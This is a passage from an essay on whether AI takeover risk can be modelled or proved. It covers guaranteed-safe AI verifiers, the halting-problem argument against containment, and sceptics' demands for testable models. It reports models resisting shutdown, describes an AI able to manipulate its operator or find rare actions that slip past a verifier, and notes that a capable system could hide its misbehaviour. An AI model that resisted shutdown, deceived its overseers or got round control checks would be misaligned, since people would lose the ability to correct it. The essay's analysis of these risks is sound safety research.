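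A one in a thousand chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. One study of strangelets reached its conclusion in about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. Expert physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

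The second row of the table is less secure than the formula. A safety argument can be flawed without there being any danger, and a black-hole disaster would also require nature to depart from well-tested laws in several ways at once. Ord and colleagues say they have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the argument failed. The staged argument about black holes addresses this problem well, because each stage covers some of the ways the previous one could fail. If three arguments each had a 1 percent chance of failing independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

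The correction has little effect on moderate estimates. If an argument gives a 10 percent risk and has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the overall risk lies between 9.99 and 10.09 percent. The correction matters far more when someone claims to have shown that AI takeover is practically impossible. Suppose a proof put the risk at one in a billion, but there was a 1 percent chance that it didn't apply to the real system, in which case the risk would be 10 percent. The overall risk would then be about 0.1 percent, which is a million times the figure in the proof but a hundred times lower than the risk without the proof.

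### What AI has instead

No calculation or proof has yet ruled out AI takeover the way these calculations ruled out catastrophes from bombs and colliders. No established law connects how developers train a system to the goals it ends up with. The worst case is also hard to bound, because assuming that an AI system has unlimited ability removes most of the obstacles to takeover from the model. Past experience is reassuring only about systems like those people have already used. The cosmic-ray argument works because natural collisions were more energetic than the LHC's, but every AI system so far has been less capable than the ones people fear most.

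Building particular AI systems with proofs of their safety may be easier than proving that AI in general is safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue for this approach in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They point out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People can therefore demand a proof that an action is safe and check it with little computation, even if they don't trust the AI that wrote it.

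Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, develop the idea into a family of designs with three parts:

| Part | What it is for | A weak version | A very ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describing how the AI's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Stating which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a group of human judges | A formal statement of everything people want in every situation |
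| Verifier | Establishing that the outputs meet the specification in the model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Omohundro gives the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. A biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, and the specification is that the machine makes nothing else. The world model describes the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it. An AI system can request any sequence, but a gatekeeper, a simple program between the AI and the machine, rejects anything not on the list. Engineers would have to prove only that the gatekeeper works and that nobody can get around it, so they would not need to understand the AI.

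Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

Their guarantees do not have to be absolute. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

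(1 − ε)ⁿ

An error rate of one in a million per step gives a guarantee of 99.9 percent over a thousand steps but only about 37 percent over a million. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs an extremely accurate model. Developers could instead approve a system for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

The bound also has to hold for the actions the AI chooses. A model might be wrong about one action in a million on average, but a system searching for a way around the rules could find that action and use it repeatedly. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a similar problem with specifications, because any measurable stand-in for "harm" is subject to Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

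### Modelling people and the physical world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted and declined to be a co-author, thinks it moves the problem without solving it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says its proponents still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

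Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers such critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as every statement in it is true. If the model specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof that the system is safe at every temperature below 50 will hold whatever the exact temperature is. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it covers everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

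Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. Predicting exactly what someone will do may require a model as complicated as an advanced AI system. Instead, the world model could list the things the person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for each one.

This works well for the DNA machine, where people's desires and beliefs make no difference, but much less well for an AI system that talks to people. Suppose the system tries to send its operator a message. If the model allows for any response, including handing over the passwords, the verifier will reject almost every message. If the model excludes that response, the proof depends on an assumption about human psychology that the AI might be able to make false. One commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and neither Ammann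 nor Dalrymple and colleagues have a detailed answer. Hatfield-Dodds considers it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations of this kind are feasible.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI reliably carrying out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough for an accurate world model. But the AI needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it has chosen, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. People also might not be able to inspect the AI's own model.

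Their best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This also answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal errors in the model. Even so, "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a system whose safety depends on a model that might be wrong.

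### Undecidable in general, provable in particular

Some researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from mathematics, that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base their argument on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

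Now suppose that someone had a procedure called Harm, which could determine whether any given program would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops. (Alfonseca and colleagues assume that T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself.) Harm could therefore determine whether T stops by checking whether the new program is harmful. Since no procedure can determine, for every T, whether T stops, Harm can't exist.

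The proof is correct, but it shows only that no single method can determine whether each possible program is safe. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a program that adds two numbers will stop.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, has since come to illustrate this well. Busy beavers are tiny programs that do as much as possible before stopping. In 2016 the record for programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, but mathematicians had not determined whether about 40 unusual programs would ever stop. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) that the record is the true maximum. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 programs stops and checked the whole proof by computer. No general method works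 for programs of every size, but their proof had to cover only one size.

A gatekeeper can also avoid the general problem by running only programs that have been proved safe. Because of undecidability, it will reject some harmless programs, which makes it less useful, but it need never approve one that breaks the specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but a superintelligent AI would be able to run any program, with the state of the whole world as input. They think restrictions tight enough to allow verification would prevent the AI from helping with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This concern is reasonable, but their theorem does not establish it. In the DNA example, the AI can run any program, because the proof is about the machine that carries out its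 requests. Hatfield-Dodds and other critics of guaranteed safe AI are asking how much useful work could pass through gatekeepers of this kind, which is an engineering question.

The theorem does not support the claim that a superintelligent AI would try to take over. It applies equally to ordinary software, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge: people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war.

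### What AI theorem-proving would make easier

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their proposal, proving even simple properties of software took specialists a lot of work. They expected AI to take over much of that work, and AI systems have since become very good at mathematics. Omohundro, a co-author, thinks this could make verified software and hardware widely available.

The verifier benefits most from AI help, because people can use a proof from an AI they don't trust. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the theorem-prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

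AI could help with specifications too, for example by translating them into formal language or finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. People would still have to decide which specification expresses what they want, because even a correct proof offers no protection if it shows that a system meets the wrong specification.

Theorem-proving helps least with the world model, because no proof can establish that a model matches the world. Researchers are working on the world model separately. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models which people can analyse formally, building on methods that measure how much a simplified model differs from the original. But Yu's review of the field, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make such a model safe to rely on.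 Mistakes in what a system observes, remembers or evaluates can also lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the system updates itself.

Proofs are therefore likely to help most where they only have to describe a piece of software or a simple device. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing insecure programs with verified ones and building chips with remote off switches that provably work. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes better software security but doesn't regard it as an AI safety programme. Better security is still relevant to takeover, because an AI system that can't break into other computers has fewer ways to gain power, and a powerful model would be harder to steal. A verified off switch would also provide part of what Carey wanted, a shutdown mechanism that works even if the AI's goal is wrong.

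Ord and colleagues' formula gives a way to estimate how much better proofs would help. They divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If the calculations are independent of the other two, then

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model, given theory) × P(calculations)

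Suppose the probabilities for an AI safety case are 99, 90 and 90 percent. The argument then has about a 20 percent chance of being flawed. Perfect theorem-proving would raise the last figure to 100 percent, but would still leave an 11 percent chance of a flaw, nearly all of it from the model.

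## Which sceptical demands can be met

Nobody can yet prove that AI will take over or that it won't, so both sides must rely on weaker evidence. Sceptics have made at least six demands of people who fear takeover. One way to judge a demand is to ask whether the sceptic's own claim, that AI will not take over, could also meet it.

| Demand | Has anyone met it for takeover? | Has anyone met it for the claim that AI won't take over? |
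|---|---|---|
| Show any formal model | Yes, many times | Yes, just as easily |
| Publish it in a journal | Partly: refereed theorems and arguments, but no calibrated model that puts the risk high | Partly: refereed criticisms, but no calibrated model that puts the risk near zero |
| Test it against data | Only for some of the steps | Only for the systems people have used so far |
| State a falsifiable hypothesis | Yes, for some of the steps | Rarely |
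| Assume nothing contested | No, and nobody could | No, and nobody could |
| Give a date | Only as a probability by a certain year | Only as a probability by a certain year |

The demand that a model make no contested assumptions is incoherent, and so is the demand for a date if it means an exact one. The other demands are fair. The most important of them is the demand for a test against data, which is also the one modellers are furthest from meeting.

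### A formal model in a good journal

Cowen made the first two demands. On EconTalk he said he wanted to see people's models, without dismissing any idea, and discuss their assumptions. Taken literally, this request is easy to meet, because anyone can write down equations in which AI takes over.

One person who took up the challenge used slave revolts. In that model, the chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe is

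1/(1 + exp(3 − 6g))

where g is the share of GDP that AI produces. The modeller chose the numbers 3 and 6 by looking at how often revolts succeeded when enslaved people made up different shares of a population. The chance is 50 percent when AI produces half of GDP and 92 percent when it produces nine tenths. The modeller had little confidence in these figures, and rightly so. The model is formal and even has some data behind it, but the data are about people in slave societies, who may have little in common with AI systems.

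Another attempt appears in a forum thread, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. In this model, AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's capacity for oversight. The commenter who built it thought it far too simple to be strong evidence. He sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

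That verdict seems right, but it shows that Cowen wanted more than a formal model. A sceptic could produce an equally formal model in which people stay in control. EleutherAI's model of governability can give either result, depending on the value of relative propagation, which nobody has measured.

Someone else in the thread thought that any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technology will lead to advanced AI or what such an AI would want. This is a good objection to precise probabilities but a poor one to models like the off-switch game, which can show what an AI's deference depends on even if nobody knows how likely such an AI is.

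Cowen's request for a refereed paper in a leading science journal is stricter. The theorems of Turner and colleagues passed review at a leading machine-learning conference, but they don't show that the risk is high. Thorstad cites refereed papers on both sides. Leonard Dung argues that AI could disempower humanity in the near term, while Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built from language models reduce the risk of catastrophe. Both papers appeared in *AI and Society*.

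Journal publication would help less than Cowen's request suggests, because review can't supply measurements that nobody has made. Referees can find mistakes in a proof or model, but so can outsiders, as titotal did with the AI 2027 model.

### How climate models performed

The climate models that Cowen held up as an example have done well when tested.

A hindcast tests a model against events that have already happened, but it can make the model look too good if the modellers adjusted it to fit those events. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared 17 projections published since 1970 with the temperatures recorded after each was published. Ten were consistent with the warming that occurred, four predicted too much and three too little.

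A model can get the physics right and still miss the temperature, because people may emit more or less than the modellers expected. Hausfather and colleagues allowed for this by comparing warming with forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7, so

warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

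Suppose a model predicted that forcing would rise by 0.6 and temperature by 0.3 degrees per decade, but forcing actually rose by 0.4 and temperature by 0.2. The temperature forecast was 50 percent too high. Yet the model and the observations both imply 1.85 degrees of warming per doubling of CO2, so the modellers correctly represented the climate's response but overestimated emissions. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. According to NASA, the study found no systematic tendency to overpredict or underpredict warming.

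Some of the success was luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive to carbon dioxide. They also counted only carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors largely cancelled out. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the most accurate of the early projections, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous". A successful test therefore doesn't prove that a model is right, although success across many models is hard to attribute to luck.

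### How Covid forecasts performed

Covid forecasters had more mixed results. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models that predicted weekly deaths in the United States. One was a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at last week's level, and nine of the other 27 did no better. A combination of all the eligible models did best, with 39 percent less error than the baseline on forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

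Errors grew quickly as teams forecast further ahead, and were about 76 percent larger at four weeks than at one. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Forecasters also tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling, so they did badly at turning points, when a good forecast would have been most useful.

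Even one week ahead, the combined forecast was usually no more accurate than extending the recent trend, though it did better at four weeks, according to *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*. Cases were harder to predict than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that ranges meant to contain the true number of cases 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew.

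Some modellers made conditional projections months ahead, such as how many people would enter hospital if vaccination reached a certain level. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed these projections. In 7 of the 14 published rounds, an unanticipated new variant invalidated the modellers' assumptions, after 22 weeks on average. Even while the assumptions were still realistic, a typical model's 95 percent ranges contained only about 40 percent of the case counts. Combining the models raised this to 79 percent.

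### Why those models could be tested

Takeover modellers lack the repeated observations and well-understood mechanisms that climate and Covid modellers had. Cramer and colleagues could compare Covid forecasts with reported deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks, and a team that made a bad forecast found out within weeks. Physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and epidemiologists knew that an outbreak grows when each case causes more than one other.

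The comparison with Covid is also partly unfair, because Covid models describe how a virus spreads after it has arrived, whereas a takeover model has to predict whether something will happen for the first time. A closer equivalent would be a 2018 forecast that a new virus would soon kill more than a million Americans, though even that forecaster could have estimated the odds from earlier pandemics.

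Climate science offers a better example. Climate modellers predict what will happen at each level of emissions, without trying to predict how much people will emit, so Hausfather and colleagues could test the predicted effects separately from the emissions. Takeover modellers can do something similar. EleutherAI's model relates misbehaviour to the growth of automation, so researchers could check that relationship even if automation grew faster or slower than expected.

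Growth forecasts have already been tested against data. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, and METR reported a speedup that had a low probability under the AI Futures Model. The models did not pass these tests easily, but the tests covered only how fast AI improves, not whether it would seek power.

A respondent to Cowen suggested another hindcast for models of runaway self-improvement, which is to check that the model doesn't imply that AI should have destroyed us in 1982. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into software, have long been able to compile improved versions of themselves. This never led to runaway improvement, because each improvement did little to help find the next. A model that predicts runaway improvement from any self-improving program therefore fails the test. The feedback equation passes if α, the degree to which better software speeds up further research,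 is low for compilers.

The track record supporting the claim that AI won't take over is short. If each year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had the same probability p of a takeover, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴, which is below 5 percent only if p is above about 53 percent. So those four years rule out only a very high annual risk. Counting the seventy years since AI's founding conference in 1956 would lower the limit to about 4 percent a year, but most computers in that period weren't capable of a takeover.

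### The ground-sloth reply

Some people think it is a mistake to demand data at all. One of them, replying to Cowen, asked how anyone 10 million years ago could have built a tested model of the danger that apes' descendants posed to ground sloths. The apes lived on another continent, and a ground sloth could have crushed one in a fight. There was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. Any warning would have had to rely on speculative stories about apes inventing weapons. Humans eventually reached the Americas, and their hunting probably helped to wipe out the ground sloths.

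The story shows that a danger can be real long before anyone can calibrate a model of it, so the lack of a calibrated model is weak evidence of safety. But someone could use the same story to defend a warning about any animal. Suppose someone had warned the sloths about a thousand species, and only one of them had descendants that would wipe the sloths out. All thousand warnings would have lacked a tested model, and 999 would have been false. The reply answers an objection to the takeover argument but gives no reason to believe the argument.

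It also understates what a model could have done. If sloths can increase by at most 2 percent a year and hunters kill 3 percent, the population shrinks by at least 1 percent a year, and a million sloths die out within about 1,400 years. This conditional result requires no knowledge of apes. It shows that any hunter that kills slow-breeding animals faster than they can reproduce would be dangerous. Some relevant data even existed by 20,000 years ago, because many of Australia's large animals had disappeared after people arrived.

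People today are in a much better position than the sloths of 10 million years ago, because AI systems already exist, developers release new ones every few months, and researchers can run experiments on them. Worriers can therefore use the reply to justify having no tested model of a whole takeover, but nobody can use it to justify failing to measure what they can measure now, such as how often AI systems resist correction and whether they pass bad behaviour on to their successors.

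### Hypotheses that could fail

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI "non-scientific" in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was getting into a danger zone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they think relies on vague theory, parables and analogies.

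Hypotheses about the steps towards a takeover can be tested before one happens, whereas a takeover itself would confirm the danger too late. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions reduced models' resistance to shutdown, which refuted any hypothesis that predicted otherwise. EleutherAI's prediction that observed misbehaviour will rise faster as AI does more of its own development could also turn out to be false. Andreessen's question about the danger zone has a partial answer, because companies such as Anthropic now set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and outside evaluators check whether models have crossed them.

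Some worriers reply that dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, or that a capable AI would hide it. Either could be true, but then good behaviour and bad behaviour in today's tests are both weak evidence. The laws of probability don't allow someone to count only the bad results. Take a person who puts the risk at 20 percent and expects a test to find misbehaviour 30 percent of the time. If finding it would raise their estimate to 40 percent, then not finding it must lower their estimate to about 11 percent, because the two possible estimates have to average 20 percent:

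0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% = 20%

The same rule applies to sceptics. A sceptic who would dismiss any misbehaviour in an artificial test as a product of the test can't treat good behaviour in one as strong evidence that a model is safe.

Andreessen's own position does badly by his standard. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is not alive and so has no goals. If this is a claim about what words like "want" mean, no observation could falsify it. It also wouldn't make anyone safer, since a program that seized the world's power stations would be just as dangerous whether or not it wanted anything. If he means that AI systems never act against people's instructions, the shutdown tests have already falsified that, since Grok 4 usually resisted even after researchers asked it to comply.

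A sceptic could, for example, predict that until 2035 no leading model will resist a clear and authorised shutdown order in more than one in a thousand realistic tests. If models become much more capable and the prediction still holds, people who worry about AI takeover should lower their estimates of the risk.

Andreessen also complains that worriers fall back on "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right that this is a bad argument, because it works equally well for any imaginary disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses Cowen of the opposite mistake, reasoning that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Cowen's demand for a model doesn't commit him to that mistake, since he granted that the lack of a paper doesn't make the worriers wrong.

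### Assumptions that nobody contests

Few sceptics explicitly ask for a model with no contested assumptions, but those who dismiss a model merely because they doubt one of its assumptions are in effect asking for one. Some people worried about AI takeover have encouraged them. Thorstad notes that Bostrom, Carlsmith, and Turner and colleagues have all understood the argument as needing few substantive assumptions about what AI systems are like. He thinks it needs more, for instance about how developers build and train the systems and how well the systems can learn human values.

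No model can satisfy this demand for someone who remains a sceptic, because a consistent sceptic always contests at least one premise. If a set of premises implies a conclusion, the conclusion must be at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Someone who gives takeover a 1 percent chance must therefore give Carlsmith's first five premises a joint probability of at most 1 percent. They must give at least one of the five a probability below 40 percent, conditional on the earlier ones, because five probabilities of 40 percent multiply to slightly more than 1 percent.

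An argument can still change a sceptic's mind. Mathematicians often accept a surprising theorem because they had already accepted the axioms. But a critic who agrees to the premises, sees where they lead, and then rejects the argument because one of them is now "contested" is setting a standard no argument could meet, including an argument for safety. Someone who gives takeover a 20 percent chance will contest at least one premise of any valid argument that it won't happen.

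The reasonable version of this demand is that modellers should state their contested assumptions and give evidence for them. Cowen asked for roughly this when he said he wanted to see the assumptions and talk about them.

### A date

Cowen's challenge to buy options that pay out when markets fall is partly a challenge to predict when takeover will happen, because options expire. An investor might give takeover a 20 percent chance, spread evenly over the next 40 years. The chance in any one year would then be only 0.5 percent, so a one-year option would probably expire worthless even if the investor's estimate were right.

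None of the models gives a date for takeover itself. The AI Futures Model gives dates for capabilities, and Carlsmith gave a probability by 2070. It is unreasonable to demand an exact date, which the models Cowen admires couldn't have provided either. Covid modellers could not predict when the next variant would arrive, although they had far more data. It is fair to ask for a probability by a given year, because others can compare it with what happens.

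Sceptics can also give such a probability, but many don't. Marcus gave a date but no probability when he denied that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Cowen wrote in his June 2023 column *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong* that he did not think AI's current trajectory posed a risk of extinction, but he gave neither a probability nor a time period.

Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is not a reason to assume it will arrive late. According to Astral Codex Ten, people spent years reasoning that because nobody could predict the date, it must be far away. AI then improved faster than most of them expected.

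### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the conclusion depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Thorstad places it on those who worry about takeover, because he thinks the claim that many AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently is strong and needs a correspondingly strong argument. He adds that governments and donors are already acting on this claim. For example, Britain held an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million. Cowen made a similar demand when he asked Hendrycks how well validated a model had to be before Hendrycks would announce a probability of doom above 80 percent (Marginal Revolution has the full list of questions).

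One person who replied to Cowen thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Drug regulators require the manufacturer to show that a new medicine is safe, rather than waiting for critics to prove that it is dangerous. The same person pointed out that machine-learning researchers, whose job is to build models, had not produced one showing that the risk from AI is low.

Thorstad's principle is mainly about what to believe, while the drug example is about what to allow, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Thorstad is right about belief, but his principle applies to low estimates of the risk as well as high ones. Putting the risk above 80 percent is a strong claim, and so is putting it below 0.1 percent. The claim that it is at least 1 percent is much weaker and needs less support.

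What to allow also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A regulator can harm patients by delaying a good drug or by approving a bad one, but the second mistake may be harder to undo. An AI takeover would be impossible to undo, by definition, which favours putting more of the burden on developers. But while drug companies can run a clinical trial, nobody has a trial that could show that a powerful AI system will never take over. Requiring developers to prove safety would therefore currently amount to a ban on powerful AI, while requiring critics to prove danger would allow almost anything. People who want either outcome should argue for it directly, since the choice of rule would decide the matter before anyone looked at the evidence.

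A better reason to make developers do more of the work is that they have most of the data. Outsiders can't calibrate a model of takeover without knowing how often AI systems misbehave inside the companies that build them, how quickly engineers fix the problems, and how much research the systems do. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic but could not publish the most informative parts. Sceptics who want a model tested against data should therefore want companies to release more data, or at least let independent modellers use it.
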